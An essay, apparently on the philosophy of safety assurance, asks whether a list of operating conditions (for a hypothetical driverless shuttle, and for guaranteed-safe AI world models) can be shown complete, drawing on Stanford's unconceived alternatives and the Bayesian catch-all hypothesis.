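# Unconceived alternatives and the catch-all hypothesis: can a list of safety conditions be shown to be complete?

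## What it means to claim that a list of conditions is complete

Engineers who certify a safety-critical system list the conditions they expect it to meet, such as temperatures, loads, weather or the behaviour of people nearby, and show by test, calculation or proof that it stays acceptably safe under them. A *completeness claim* is the claim that the list contains every condition that could materially change the chance of a given harm. Engineers need some version of this claim to conclude that a system which is safe under the listed conditions is also safe in use, but nobody can check it by reading the list.

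Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem. A scientist who accepts a theory because its rivals have failed has compared it only with the rivals that somebody thought of. Two ideas from that literature, the problem of unconceived alternatives and the catch-all hypothesis of Bayesian probability theory, apply to safety lists with little change. Recent proposals to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees also depend on claims of completeness.

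### A driverless shuttle and its list

A hypothetical driverless shuttle runs between a railway station and a university campus. Its engineers have proved that the probability of injuring anyone on a single trip is one in a billion when four conditions stay within listed ranges: rainfall of 0 to 10 millimetres an hour, light from full day down to street lighting, a dry or wet asphalt road, and traffic made up of cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

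The International Organization for Standardization has a standard for real vehicles of this type, which are driverless and follow a fixed route at low speed (ISO, 2021). It requires the maker to specify "at least" nine attributes: speed (no more than 32 km/h), area of application, route, lighting, weather, road condition, the presence of vulnerable road users (such as pedestrians), static obstacles, and connectivity. The words "at least" leave the list open, and the clause contains no rule for when to stop adding to it.

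Such a list describes the vehicle's *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which its makers designed it to work. *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that standards and laws now treat the domain as a fundamental document for assuring the safety of automated driving, but that few established methods exist for working with one.

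Shakeri (2024) gave the idea a simple mathematical form in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*. Each attribute, such as rain or road surface, has a set of possible values, labelled D₁, D₂ and so on. The product D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ contains every combination of one value from each attribute and represents everything the vehicle might drive through. The operational design domain is the part of this product that satisfies every statement in the specification, for instance "rain at most 10 mm/h". A monitor on board measures the current values and checks whether their combination lies inside the domain. If the shuttle is about to leave its domain, ISO requires it to bring itself to a standstill. The scheme depends on the choice of the n attributes, because a feature of the street that nobody made an attribute appears neither in the domain nor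 in the larger product.

### What a proof covers

A proof about the shuttle is strictly a proof about a *world model*, the mathematical description of the shuttle's surroundings that the proof relies on. This model might contain equations for braking on wet asphalt, a distribution for how often pedestrians step off the kerb, and the camera's error rate at each light level. The engineers obtain a *model-relative guarantee*, a proof or bound on harm that holds if the world model is right.

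In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose to base AI safety on guarantees of this kind. Their scheme combines a world model with a safety specification, which describes mathematically what effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which supplies a proof or a probability bound that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. Definition 3.1 sets three criteria for a system to count as guaranteed safe. The specification must encode the risks that society accepts, and the guarantee must be quantitative. The remaining criterion, which concerns completeness, is that the world model should include "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should over-approximate these effects, allowing too much rather than too little. A model of the campus road would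 over-approximate if it let a pedestrian do anything a human body can do.

The same paper adds that the world model need not be complete, since the right level of detail depends on the specification and the context of use. The two claims are consistent, because the shuttle's engineers can leave out irrelevant details such as the colour of the station roof. But to decide what is "relevant", the engineers must already know which features of the world affect the chance of harm.

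That knowledge can fail in unexpected places. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, reproduce a photograph of street art on a building that an object-recognition network classified as a bus. They argue that people write operating domains in human terms such as fog, signs and road layout, while a neural network responds to arrays of numbers, and the features that mislead it may not appear on a list that humans would write. In this short position paper, they say they do not know how feasible it would be to recover the network's own domain. Still, the photograph shows that whether a painted wall is relevant depends on the shuttle's software as well as on the street.

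Checking that a world model is consistent does not reveal what it lacks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as programs where building them by hand is impractical. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They asked five language models to turn nine simple games into formal models with players, states, actions and transition probabilities. Each language model tried three times per game, for 135 attempts in total. All but one attempt passed a strict mechanical audit, which tested among other things whether the program ran and whether its probabilities summed to 1. Only 28 of the 134 valid models exactly matched the reference the researchers had written, and average structural agreement was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

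Some of that mismatch is harmless, since two competent people may divide the same game into states differently, and invented structure was a bigger problem than omission. Yet even the language model with the best coverage reproduced only 56% of the reference structure on average. That was for games with known rules and a reference to check against, and no such reference exists for a street.

### Four ways a list falls short

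An *unlisted condition* is any relevant condition missing from the list, whatever the reason. The shuttle's list can have four kinds of gap.

A specification can omit an attribute altogether. Smoke is an example, since Shakeri notes that a vehicle might carry no detector for it. He also describes a "permissive assumption", under which a specification that omits an attribute allows all of that attribute's values. On this reading, a shuttle that drives into smoke from a burning litter bin is still inside its domain, and its monitor will raise no alarm. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) favours restrictive definitions over permissive ones, which work by exclusion. A restrictive domain admits only what its authors have expressly included. That rule is more cautious, but it does little about smoke, because the shuttle cannot stop for a value it does not measure.

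A list can include an attribute but omit some of its values. ISO requires these vehicles to detect pedestrians moving at up to 8 km/h, and lets the parties to a particular service require a higher speed. Someone running to catch the shuttle moves faster than 8 km/h, so if engineers took that as the top of the range, their list includes pedestrians but omits the runner's speed. Here a restrictive rule does help, provided that the sensors measure that speed correctly.

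A list can include every value of each attribute and still lack a combination of values. A camera may cope with rain alone and dusk alone but have trouble with headlamps reflected in wet asphalt at dusk. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, warn that some combinations of factors produce unexpected and dangerous results even after engineers have dealt with each factor separately. The number of combinations is also a practical obstacle, since four attributes with ten values each give 10,000 combinations, and a fifth makes it 100,000. A specification built from separate statements joined by "and" permits all of them, including those that nobody analysed. A proof has an advantage over testing here because it can cover every combination at once, but the advantage holds only as far as the world model represents how the factors interact. If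 the model treats the camera's errors in rain and its errors at dusk as independent, the proof will cover rain at dusk but give the wrong result for it.

Lastly, the analysts can consider a condition and leave it out. They may, for example, judge ice too rare on this route. Koopman and Fratrik caution that engineers are tempted to declare a combination of conditions "unlikely" even though, in a large fleet, unlikely things happen frequently to some vehicle. Analysts may also omit a condition because it is too granular. Shakeri observes that some standards might count the type of asphalt as relevant while others leave it out for this reason.

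The smoke, the runner and the wet dusk may each be an *unconceived condition*, meaning an unlisted condition that none of the analysts had thought of. The analysts did know about the ice, so if it turns out to matter, it is an *underappreciated risk*, meaning a known risk whose probability or importance they judged far too low. An underappreciated risk can also be on the list, with an estimate that is far too low. More data on winter temperatures would have corrected the judgement about ice, but no amount of data on rain, light, surface and traffic would have led the analysts to list smoke. For that they needed *awareness growth*, which means coming to consider a possibility that they had not previously been able to name.

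Whether a condition is "unconceived" depends on which group of people is meant. Koopman and Fratrik compiled several pages of factors from their own work on autonomous vehicles, including bouncing drink cans, funeral processions, salt spray, street dining and the chairs some residents use to reserve parking spaces. They called the result "almost certainly incomplete". Their stated purpose was to prevent one company from having an accident because of something another company already knew. A team can use such a list to add conditions it had not conceived of, but not conditions that no team has met.

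A list can also go out of date. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) mentions the arrival of e-scooters and the spread of face masks during a pandemic as changes in what a vehicle encounters. A claim that a list is complete must therefore specify a date and a place as well as a harm.

### Whether there is a gap, and how often it matters

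People who argue about completeness often confuse credence with the *unlisted-condition rate*. Credence here is the degree of belief that the list is missing at least one condition. The unlisted-condition rate is the chance that a single use of the system meets a condition not on the list, and statisticians call the corresponding quantity the missing mass.

Marko and colleagues hold that it is "inherently impossible" to define an operational design domain completely, because anything physically possible can happen on a road, so any line between the relevant and irrelevant parts of the world will be wrong somewhere. They also accept that engineers must draw the line, since a specification has to be finite. Their argument gives us reason to be almost certain that something is missing, but very little information about how often the missing conditions occur. Cyclists on a motorway, one of their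 examples, may turn up once in a thousand journeys or once in ten million, and whether a safety case succeeds depends on that rate.

The rate enters the probability of harm as follows. Let *c* be the unlisted-condition rate, *a* the probability of harm on a trip that meets only listed conditions, and *b* the probability of harm on a trip that meets an unlisted one. Every trip is of one sort or the other, so

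P(harm) = (1 − c)a + cb.

For the shuttle, *a* is the proved figure, one in a billion. Suppose, for illustration, that one trip in 10,000 meets an unlisted condition and that one in 100 of those trips ends in an injury. The first term is then almost exactly one in a billion, and the second is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the proved figure. For a fleet that makes 2,000 trips a day, that means an average of about one injury every sixteen months, compared with one in about 1,400 years at the proved rate.

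The term *cb* is what an analysis ought to hold back for what is not on its list. The probability of harm that it actually sets aside for this purpose is its *reserve*. With *a* and *b* fixed at the values above, the total depends on *c* like this:

| Trips that meet an unlisted condition | Probability of harm per trip | Multiple of the proved figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 2 in a billion | 2 |
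| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 10 million | 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in a million | 1,001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | 10,001 |

Improving the proof would achieve almost nothing in the lower rows. If the engineers cut *a* tenfold, to one in ten billion, the total in the worked case would fall by less than a tenth of one per cent. For the proved figure to account for at least half of the risk, *cb* must be no larger than about *a*, so *c* must be no larger than about *a/b*, which here is one trip in ten million. The lower the risk claimed, the closer to complete the list must be. This helps to explain the word "materially" in the definition of a completeness claim, because a condition that an engineer could ignore beside a risk of one in a thousand may add far more than a risk of one in a billion.

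The formula has a precedent in work on global catastrophes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers a report that puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, so the paper gives the overall probability as P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A), where X means the disaster happens and A means the argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the overall probability of disaster is just over one in a million.

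The total matches the shuttle's, but the inputs differ in kind. Their P(¬A) is a credence about whether a single argument is sound, while *c* is a frequency across trips. Their A can also fail for reasons other than omissions, such as a wrong background theory or an arithmetical mistake, and such errors could make the shuttle's *a* wrong even if the list were perfect.

The credence that a list is incomplete helps determine the expected rate of unlisted conditions. Suppose one engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the list is incomplete, and that if it is, one trip in 500 will meet an unlisted condition. Her expected rate is 0.05 × 1/500, or one in 10,000. A colleague is certain that the list is incomplete and puts the rate at one in 10,000. If they agree about *b*, they must give the same probability of harm for tomorrow's first trip, despite disagreeing about whether the list is complete.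 But they should respond differently to experience. After 5,000 trips in which nothing unlisted occurred (and somebody would have noticed if it had), the first engineer can be almost certain that the list is complete. Her colleague, who gave such a run a probability of about 60%, has learned little.

When a stated probability is extremely low, practically any alternative value is higher. Ord and colleagues gave this answer to the objection that unlisted conditions could just as well lower a risk as raise it. For the shuttle, unlisted conditions raise the total whenever *b* exceeds one in a billion, and it is hard to see why a vehicle would be that safe in circumstances nobody designed it for. The answer works only when *a* is very small. If the proved figure were one in a thousand, the same reserve of one in a million would change it by a tenth of one per cent, which is too little to matter.

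*b* may be the harder of the two unknowns to estimate, because nobody can simulate a condition without a description of it. Engineers can still influence *b*. A shuttle that travels slowly and stops when its sensors disagree will often do less harm in smoke than a fast one, even if its designers never considered smoke.

Even if no conditions are missing, the proved figure *a* has a weakness: it is an average over the listed conditions, weighted by how often each occurs, so it can be wrong if those frequencies are wrong. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who reverses the proportions measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the ratio found in Germany, the figure is 90.7%. Both testers had a complete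 list of animals, and their results differed only because of the proportions they used. Wiesbrock therefore treats completeness and representativeness as separate demands on a test set, and a safety case can meet either without the other.

### Elimination and the possibilities nobody stated

A hazard analysis is usually an *eliminative inference*, in which someone accepts one possibility because all the others considered have been ruled out. The shuttle's engineers list the ways it could injure someone, show that each is prevented or very improbable, and conclude that it is safe. Much scientific reasoning works the same way. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) describes Bayesian model comparison as eliminative in a graded sense, because a theory is eliminated when its probability becomes very low relative to that of better alternatives. The comparison includes only the theories under consideration,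 so a theory can be far more probable than the others and still be false.

*Unconceived alternatives* are possibilities that nobody has thought of but that would compete with the known ones if someone did. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued from the history of science that such alternatives have repeatedly existed and later been accepted. A long, fruitless search for further possibilities is some evidence that few remain. But *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) points out that, in physics, such a search may also fail because the scientists were not diligent or clever enough. The shuttle's engineers face the same ambiguity when a third brainstorming session adds nothing to their list.

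The *catch-all hypothesis*, which the philosopher Abner Shimony brought into Bayesian reasoning, is the hypothesis that none of the explicitly stated hypotheses is true. Probabilities over all the possibilities must sum to one, so a reasoner whose stated hypotheses already sum to one has given the catch-all zero and has claimed, intentionally or not, that her list is complete. Otherwise, she has to say how much probability the catch-all gets. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024), which concerns a conjecture in particle physics, explicitly assigns prior probabilities to hypotheses that stand for unconceived explanations of the evidence. Its imagined physicists differ only in those priors. The pessimist about the conjecture gives more probability to unconceived alternatives than the optimist does, and this difference is enough to make them disagree about the conjecture.

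This leaves two questions about a safety list. The first is whether anyone can justifiably claim that it is complete for a stated harm, place and period. The second is how large the reserve should be when nobody can.

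## What the history of science shows about unconceived alternatives

Scientists have long listed possible explanations and ruled some out, and later scientists can often see which explanations were missing. Several philosophers have used this history to ask whether anyone can know that such a list is complete. Their arguments are about theories, and some are stronger or weaker when applied to a list of road conditions.

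### Duhem's question about light

Nineteenth-century physicists mainly explained light either as a stream of tiny, very fast projectiles, as Isaac Newton had, or as a wave travelling through a medium. Newton's theory implied that light moves faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault compared the two speeds, found that light moves more slowly in water, and concluded that Newton's theory was incompatible with the facts.

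The French physicist Pierre Duhem agreed that something in Newton's system was wrong, but he denied that an experiment of this kind could establish the rival theory. Duhem (1954), in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the English version of part of a 1914 book, points out that Newton's prediction depended on a group of assumptions, including some about the forces that water exerts on the projectiles. Foucault had shown that at least one of these assumptions was false, but not which. A determined physicist could have kept the idea that light consists of projectiles and changed another assumption.

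Even after rejecting the theory that light consists of projectiles, a physicist would have needed to know that a wave was the only other possibility before concluding that light was one. In geometry, if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other must be true. Duhem doubted that two hypotheses in physics are ever related in this way. Light might be projectiles or a wave, he wrote, but was it "forbidden to be anything else at all"? Marshall quotes this passage in the seminar handout *Stanford* (2021) to explain why elimination needs a full list of candidates. Physicists have since replaced both accounts of light with a quantum mechanical one.

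*Crucial Experiments* (2026) answers Duhem by lowering the standard for a crucial experiment. According to the paper, philosophers neglected these experiments because they assumed that one has to decisively defeat every possible rival. The paper counts an experiment as crucial if it tests two or more rival hypotheses, confirms one and refutes the others. Experiments like Foucault's can qualify as comparisons between stated rivals. But meeting this standard doesn't show that there are no unstated rivals, which a completeness claim requires.

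### Stanford's argument from history

The philosopher Lawrence Sklar asked in the title of a 1981 paper whether "unborn hypotheses" have rights. He assumed that there are "vast numbers of perfectly respectable scientific hypotheses" that nobody has yet thought of. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff 2011) reports that Kyle Stanford criticised Sklar for assuming this without argument. Stanford held that the bare possibility of a rival is no reason to doubt the theory we have, so a doubter needs evidence that rivals exist. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he looked for that evidence in the history of science.

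*A conceptual problem for Stanford’s New Induction* (2022) sets out his argument in four steps:

1. In some field, scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without having conceived of a relevant alternative to it.
2. So scientists are probably not good at conceiving of all the relevant alternatives in that field.
3. Eliminative inference is reliable only for people who are good at this.
4. So scientists probably cannot make reliable eliminative inferences in that field.

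The third step is Duhem's point about light. To support the first step, Stanford listed eight successions of theories. In medicine, for example, scientists explained disease by an imbalance of humours, later by bad air, then by contagion and finally by germs. On Stanford's account, the supporters of each explanation had not conceived of its successors. His paper *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* counts an alternative as relevant only if the evidence available at the time confirmed it well and a real scientific community later embraced it. This excludes fantasies such as an all-deceiving demon.

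Stanford accepted that elimination often works in ordinary life. He aimed his argument at theories about remote subjects, such as the constitution of matter or the early history of the Earth. He recommended instrumentalism about these theories, which means using them as tools without believing that they are literally true. His opponents are scientific realists, who hold that the central claims of our best theories are at least probably or approximately true.

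### What Darwin did not conceive

Stanford examined three nineteenth-century theories of heredity in detail, beginning with Charles Darwin's hypothesis of pangenesis. Darwin supposed that every unit of the body throws off minute particles, which he called gemmules. The gemmules collect in the reproductive cells, and each one produces a part in the offspring like the part it came from. "Each separate unit generates its kind", he wrote in a passage that the magazine Vision reprints.

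On this theory, a mother's hand is a cause of her daughter's hand. If the cells of the mother's hand changed, they would throw off modified gemmules, so the theory could also explain how a child might inherit a change that a parent acquired during life.

Darwin failed to consider that a mother's hand and her daughter's might have a common cause. Hereditary material in the egg from which the mother grew influenced the development of her hand. She passed some of that material on to the egg from which her daughter grew, where it influenced the daughter's hand in a similar way. The mother's hand itself contributed nothing to her daughter's. This account and Darwin's both predict that children will resemble their parents, so he could not have used the resemblance to choose between them even if he had thought of both.

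According to Ruhmkorff's summary of Stanford's findings, Francis Galton and August Weismann, who worked on the same problem, overlooked other possibilities. Galton did not consider that a unit of hereditary information might be expressed or not depending on its relations to other units. Weismann did not conceive of a process that would leave a full copy of the hereditary information in specialised cells, such as those of skin or muscle.

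The cases are less clear evidence of overconfidence. *Presume It Not* (2017) re-analyses the same research and argues that biologists have long known the danger of accepting a theory because it is the best explanation available. Darwin called pangenesis a "provisional hypothesis", which fits that reading. But his caution did not give him the alternative he was missing. Similarly, engineers who write "this list may be incomplete" at the top of a hazard analysis are being honest, but the warning does not identify any hazards they have missed.

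### The limits of theorists

An older argument against realism, the pessimistic induction, also starts from past failures. It holds that successful past theories have typically turned out to be false, so today's probably will too. *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record* (Magnus 2009) compares it premise by premise with Stanford's argument, which philosophers call the new induction. Stanford's argument generalises from scientists rather than from theories, and it threatens only those theories that scientists reached by elimination.

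Realists reply that today's theories are better than those of the past. Peter Lipton compared the history of science to natural selection, in which weak theories die out and the survivors are fitter. Magnus answers that natural selection can only act on variants that have arisen, and scientists can only choose among theories that somebody has imagined. Scientists can therefore test a theory far better without getting better at thinking of rivals to it. Similarly, better data on rain did not help the shuttle's engineers think of smoke.

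Anjan Chakravartty called Stanford's new induction a red herring. Realists already have to answer the pessimistic induction, and many do so by arguing that the parts of old theories responsible for their success survive in current ones. If that answer succeeds, Chakravartty argued, it also answers Stanford's argument, because any theory we have yet to conceive will preserve the parts responsible for the success of ours. Stanford replied that scientists can identify those parts only with hindsight, so realists cannot say which parts of today's theories to believe. Magnus adds that Stanford's argument is the more fundamental of the two, because the limits of theorists would help to explain why their theories failed. He also gives a reason to expect such limits that does not depend on past failures. Scientists make progress by working within a shared framework that they do not constantly question,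 and they would get little done if they first surveyed every alternative to it.

The argument that later theories preserve parts of earlier ones may support trust in scientific theories, but it doesn't show that a safety list is complete. Suppose engineers add smoke to a list that already contains rain, light, road surface and traffic. The four old entries were correct and remain on the list, but a passenger could still have been injured in smoke before it was added.

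Other realists argue that scientists have become better at finding alternatives. In *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”*, Muntean (2022) quotes Michael Devitt, who points to a steady improvement in scientific methods over recent centuries, aided by technology. Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that Stanford's evidence concerns a few individuals in a small scientific community, whereas today's communities are larger and better connected. Stanford answers that modern institutions have made science more conservative. He grants that today's communities test theories better than their predecessors did, but argues that they are worse at conceiving fundamentally new ones.

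Godfrey-Smith's point has some force for safety lists, since engineers who pool their experience will catch conditions that one team would miss. But the shuttle's engineers need their list before the first passenger boards, and a community can take much longer than that to find what its members missed. Ruhmkorff observes that the scientific community corrected the omissions of Darwin, Galton and Weismann fairly quickly by historical standards, which in this case means decades.

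### Whether any alternatives remain

Ruhmkorff accepts, for the sake of argument, that individual scientists are bad at noticing plausible alternatives. But he denies that we can infer from this whether any such alternatives exist. Similarly, if people are bad at detecting tigers, it does not follow that tigers are probably always nearby.

He also argues that Stanford's sample is biased. Stanford studied successions of theories about the same phenomenon. At most one theory in each succession can be right by the standards of current science, so all the earlier ones were certain to count as failures. The current theory is the only one that might have no unconceived rivals, but neither side can use it as evidence because nobody knows whether any remain.

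Suppose that a field has only four plausible theories and that scientists think of them one at a time, with the true one last. They will have accepted a theory three times without having conceived of its successor, but their present theory will be true. The first three replacements could look the same in a field with an endless supply of plausible theories. Stanford's record fits both kinds of field, so we cannot tell from it which kind we are in. If plausible theories are scarce, past failures are encouraging, since each one leaves fewer ways to be wrong. Ruhmkorff counts these points, if correct, as a victory for realism, but he adds that realists have still not shown that further alternatives are unlikely.

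In a later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Ruhmkorff argues that evidence of this kind may come in the long run. A theory might remain stable for a very long time despite scientists' vigorous attempts to replace it. It might also fit well with theories in other fields, and scientific institutions might have been open enough that somebody would probably have found a plausible rival if there were one. Like masons who begin a cathedral knowing that they will not see it finished, the people who first accepted the theory would die long before this evidence arrived.

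One view is that scientists should meanwhile withhold belief, because they should never go beyond their present evidence. Ruhmkorff tentatively defends a more permissive view, on which a scientist may rationally be optimistic or pessimistic about whether unconceived alternatives remain, which he states in terms of the probability of the catch-all hypothesis. He argues partly on practical grounds that some people may do better research if they believe the theory they are working on, and that a general duty of agnosticism could discourage them. This reason does not carry over well to safety, because an optimistic physicist mostly risks her own time, whereas an optimistic engineer also puts passengers and pedestrians at risk, and they gain little from the engineer's enthusiasm.

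The same paper describes two ways a scientist can be wrong in thinking she has covered every possibility. She may miss one, or her list may be logically exhaustive but include an entry too general to evaluate. "The Earth's rotation fully explains the Sun's apparent motion" and "it does not" cover every case, but the second statement includes too many different possibilities to yield a definite prediction. A safety list can have the same problem. If the shuttle's engineers added "any other obstacle" to their list, it would cover every solid object in the road, but they would have no test to run for that entry.

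Muntean argues that scientists can sometimes eliminate alternatives that nobody has conceived. He models a theory as a set of terms and the properties it attaches to them. When physicists identified light waves with electromagnetic waves, any theory of light also had to agree with the evidence about electricity and magnetism. This eliminated theories of light that conflicted with that evidence, including ones nobody had formulated. Muntean thinks that a scientific community that merely expects such a unification is already less exposed to Stanford's problem.

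The argument has a narrow scope, and Muntean acknowledges most of its limits. It applies only when scientists already have the right terms and properties but have not combined them. He says that cases where they lack a term or a property are more common in the history of science. He also gives no proof of the formal result that is meant to show that the space of alternatives shrinks.

The shuttle's list has gaps of both kinds. Rain at dusk is a combination of conditions already on the list, and known physics can rule out some groups of combinations, such as all those in which ice forms on a road at 30°C. Smoke needed a new attribute, so the engineers could have checked combinations of their four existing attributes indefinitely without finding smoke or ruling it out.

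### From theories to conditions

*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* describes how Brad Wray and Darrell Rowbottom extended Stanford's argument from unconceived theories to unconceived instruments, experiments, models and methods. For example, physicists did not at first recognise that Newton's mechanics could deal with real pendulums, which have friction and move in three dimensions, because they had not yet developed suitable models. A missing road condition is even less like a missing theory than a missing model or instrument is, and several of the objections to Stanford's argument seem to apply differently to it.

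Safety conditions do not compete with one another as scientific theories do. If the common-cause account of heredity is right, pangenesis is wrong, but smoke, a running pedestrian and a wet road at dusk can all be real and all be missing from the same list. Ruhmkorff's complaint about biased samples is therefore much weaker here. At most one theory in a succession is true, whereas each omitted condition that engineers discover is still an omission after they discover the next. A record of discovered omissions can still mislead, because it leaves out lists that had no gaps.

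An overlooked condition is also less likely to be harmless than an overlooked theory. If scientists have accepted a true theory, it remains true even if they never thought of its rivals. The shuttle's engineers cannot be lucky in this way, because handling rain correctly does not protect the shuttle against smoke.

Conditions are more numerous as well. Let *N* be the number of relevant conditions and *d* the proportion of them that analysts manage to list. The number missing is then

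*N*(1 − *d*).

If analysts find 90% of the conditions (*d* = 90%), they miss one when there are ten and a hundred when there are a thousand. Stanford's history is evidence that *d* is below 100%, but Ruhmkorff objects that it is not evidence about *N*, which might be very small for theories. For an open street, there is a separate reason to think *N* is large, because a handful of attributes produces thousands of combinations. Most of these are harmless, but *N* would be small only if the harmful ones were very rare. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that alternatives are plentiful for streets than for theories, where Stanford could not establish it.

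The word "relevant" also causes less trouble for road conditions than for scientific theories. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* asks who decides whether an unconceived theory was relevant. If current scientists decide, they will dismiss most of the theories on Stanford's list as false. If past scientists decide, a historian has to work out how they would have judged a theory they never saw. Magnus gives the example of special relativity, which would have looked like a sceptical fantasy to physicists in 1785 because all the objects they had observed moved too slowly for its effects to show. A road condition is relevant if it materially changes the chance of harm, whatever anyone thinks of it. Smoke would do so even if every engineer had thought it too far-fetched to list.

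Safety conditions are local, however, which makes evidence from the history of science harder to use. In his cathedral paper, Ruhmkorff asks why failures in nineteenth-century work on heredity should cast doubt on modern genetics rather than on chemistry. It is even less clear why they should cast doubt on a list of conditions for one campus road. Ruhmkorff finds more promise in the method of John Ioannidis, who explained the high failure rate of published medical findings by features of the research, such as small samples and a bias towards publishing positive results. A safety analyst could likewise look at how earlier teams produced their lists. If a small team listed the conditions for a new technology in a few weeks, its record is better evidence about the next such team than Darwin's work on heredity is.

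Locality also makes the search easier. Someone can walk the shuttle's route every day for a year and write down what they find, but no one can survey the possible theories of matter this way. Evidence that little remains to be found on the route might come within a few years rather than several generations, although it would gradually go out of date as the street changed.

The greatest difference is that engineers can keep some conditions out. Magnus describes a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects, four of whom the evidence clears. The detective can be confident that the fifth is guilty because nobody else could have reached the house. Engineers can create similar seclusion by running the shuttle in a fenced and covered lane, which keeps out cyclists, hail and low sun, along with many things they have never thought of. Scientists cannot exclude unconceived theories in this way.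 The lane still has weaknesses, since somebody may leave a gate open, and smoke that would blow away on a street may linger under a roof.

Stanford's premises therefore do not all apply equally to a safety list. Duhem's requirement applies in a looser form. The engineers can tolerate missing conditions that are rare or mild enough, but they need some reason to think that any missing conditions are. The claim that people are poor at exhausting an open-ended set of possibilities also applies, since Stanford suggests that this may be a general feature of human thinking. His historical premise does not apply by itself, and an engineer who wants to use a similar premise needs the record of comparable systems and of what their designers left out.

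Where that record is poor and the surroundings are open, these premises support the judgement that a list is probably incomplete, but they do not yield a numerical probability. Magnus considers estimating one by counting cases. If unconceived alternatives had undermined 90% of the theories that historians studied, one might give the next theory a 90% chance of being undermined too. He doubts that this would work, because scientists' reasons for relying on elimination, and the obstacles to surveying the alternatives, vary too much from field to field for the cases to form one population. The settings that a safety list might cover, such as a busy street, a fenced lane and a warehouse, differ at least as much as scientific fields do.

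Even if we had a reliable 90% credence that the list is missing something, we would not know how often unlisted conditions occur, because a hundred missing conditions may together occur less often than a single common one.

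## The catch-all hypothesis in Bayesian probability

In Bayesian probability theory, people express their beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives. Anyone who suspects that a list of hypotheses is incomplete needs to include a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if every stated hypothesis is false. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether anyone can assign it a probability.

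### Why Bayes' rule needs a complete list

In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) describe a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against food poisoning. She orders five dishes and checks each for salmonella with a test strip. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one, and that the strips are always accurate. All five dishes test positive.

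She can revise her beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

H is a hypothesis, such as "the kitchen is careless", and E is the evidence. P(H) is the *prior*, her probability for the hypothesis before the tests, and P(H | E) is the *posterior*, her probability after them. P(E | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. To find P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, she multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adds up the results. The sum has to cover every possibility, because if she omits a hypothesis that could have produced the evidence, P(E) will be too small and the posteriors of the other hypotheses too large.

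The likelihood of five positives is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If the inspector starts with a probability of one half for each, she ends up more than 99.9999% certain that the kitchen is careless. But even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only about once in 3,000 visits, so she wonders whether the strips themselves were contaminated and would have turned positive on anything.

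The probabilities of her two stated hypotheses already add up to one, so she must give this idea a probability of zero. No evidence can raise it, because the numerator of Bayes' rule is the probability that the hypothesis is true *and* the evidence occurs, which cannot exceed the probability that the hypothesis is true. Romanovskiy's master's thesis, *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that* (2022), sets out this proof and applies it to general relativity. Physicists who had spread all their credence over older theories would have had to give Einstein's theory zero when he introduced it, and no later observation could have changed that.

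The rule can also fail to give an answer. Suppose the shuttle's engineers are certain that only rain or darkness can obscure the road, and the shuttle then drives into smoke on a dry afternoon. Under every hypothesis they have stated, this event has probability zero, so P(E) is zero and they cannot divide by it.

The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended assigning a probability of zero only to logical falsehoods and a probability of one only to logical truths, a principle he called Cromwell's rule. "Something not on our list happened" is not a logical falsehood, so an engineer who follows the rule must give it a probability above zero.

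### Shimony and Earman on the catch-all's prior

Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists add a catch-all to the hypotheses that somebody has seriously put forward. De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, finds the idea in earlier remarks by the statistician Leonard Savage. Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a numerical prior. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, quotes his reason, which is that each investigation sets up "a kind of 'local' universe of discourse", and scientists can calculate probabilities inside it without settling what lies outside.

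In 1992, John Earman described what would happen if the catch-all did have a numerical probability. When somebody proposes a new theory, scientists "shave off" part of the catch-all's probability and give it to the new theory, while the older theories keep the probabilities they had. Earman saw two difficulties with this. First, it does not describe scientific revolutions well, because a radically new theory can change what scientists think of all the old ones. Second, each new theory gets a smaller prior than the last. If the catch-all starts at 0.10 and each new theory takes half of what remains, the first gets 0.05 and the tenth gets about 0.0001. Eventually a new theory's prior would be so low that it had little chance of being accepted, however good it was.

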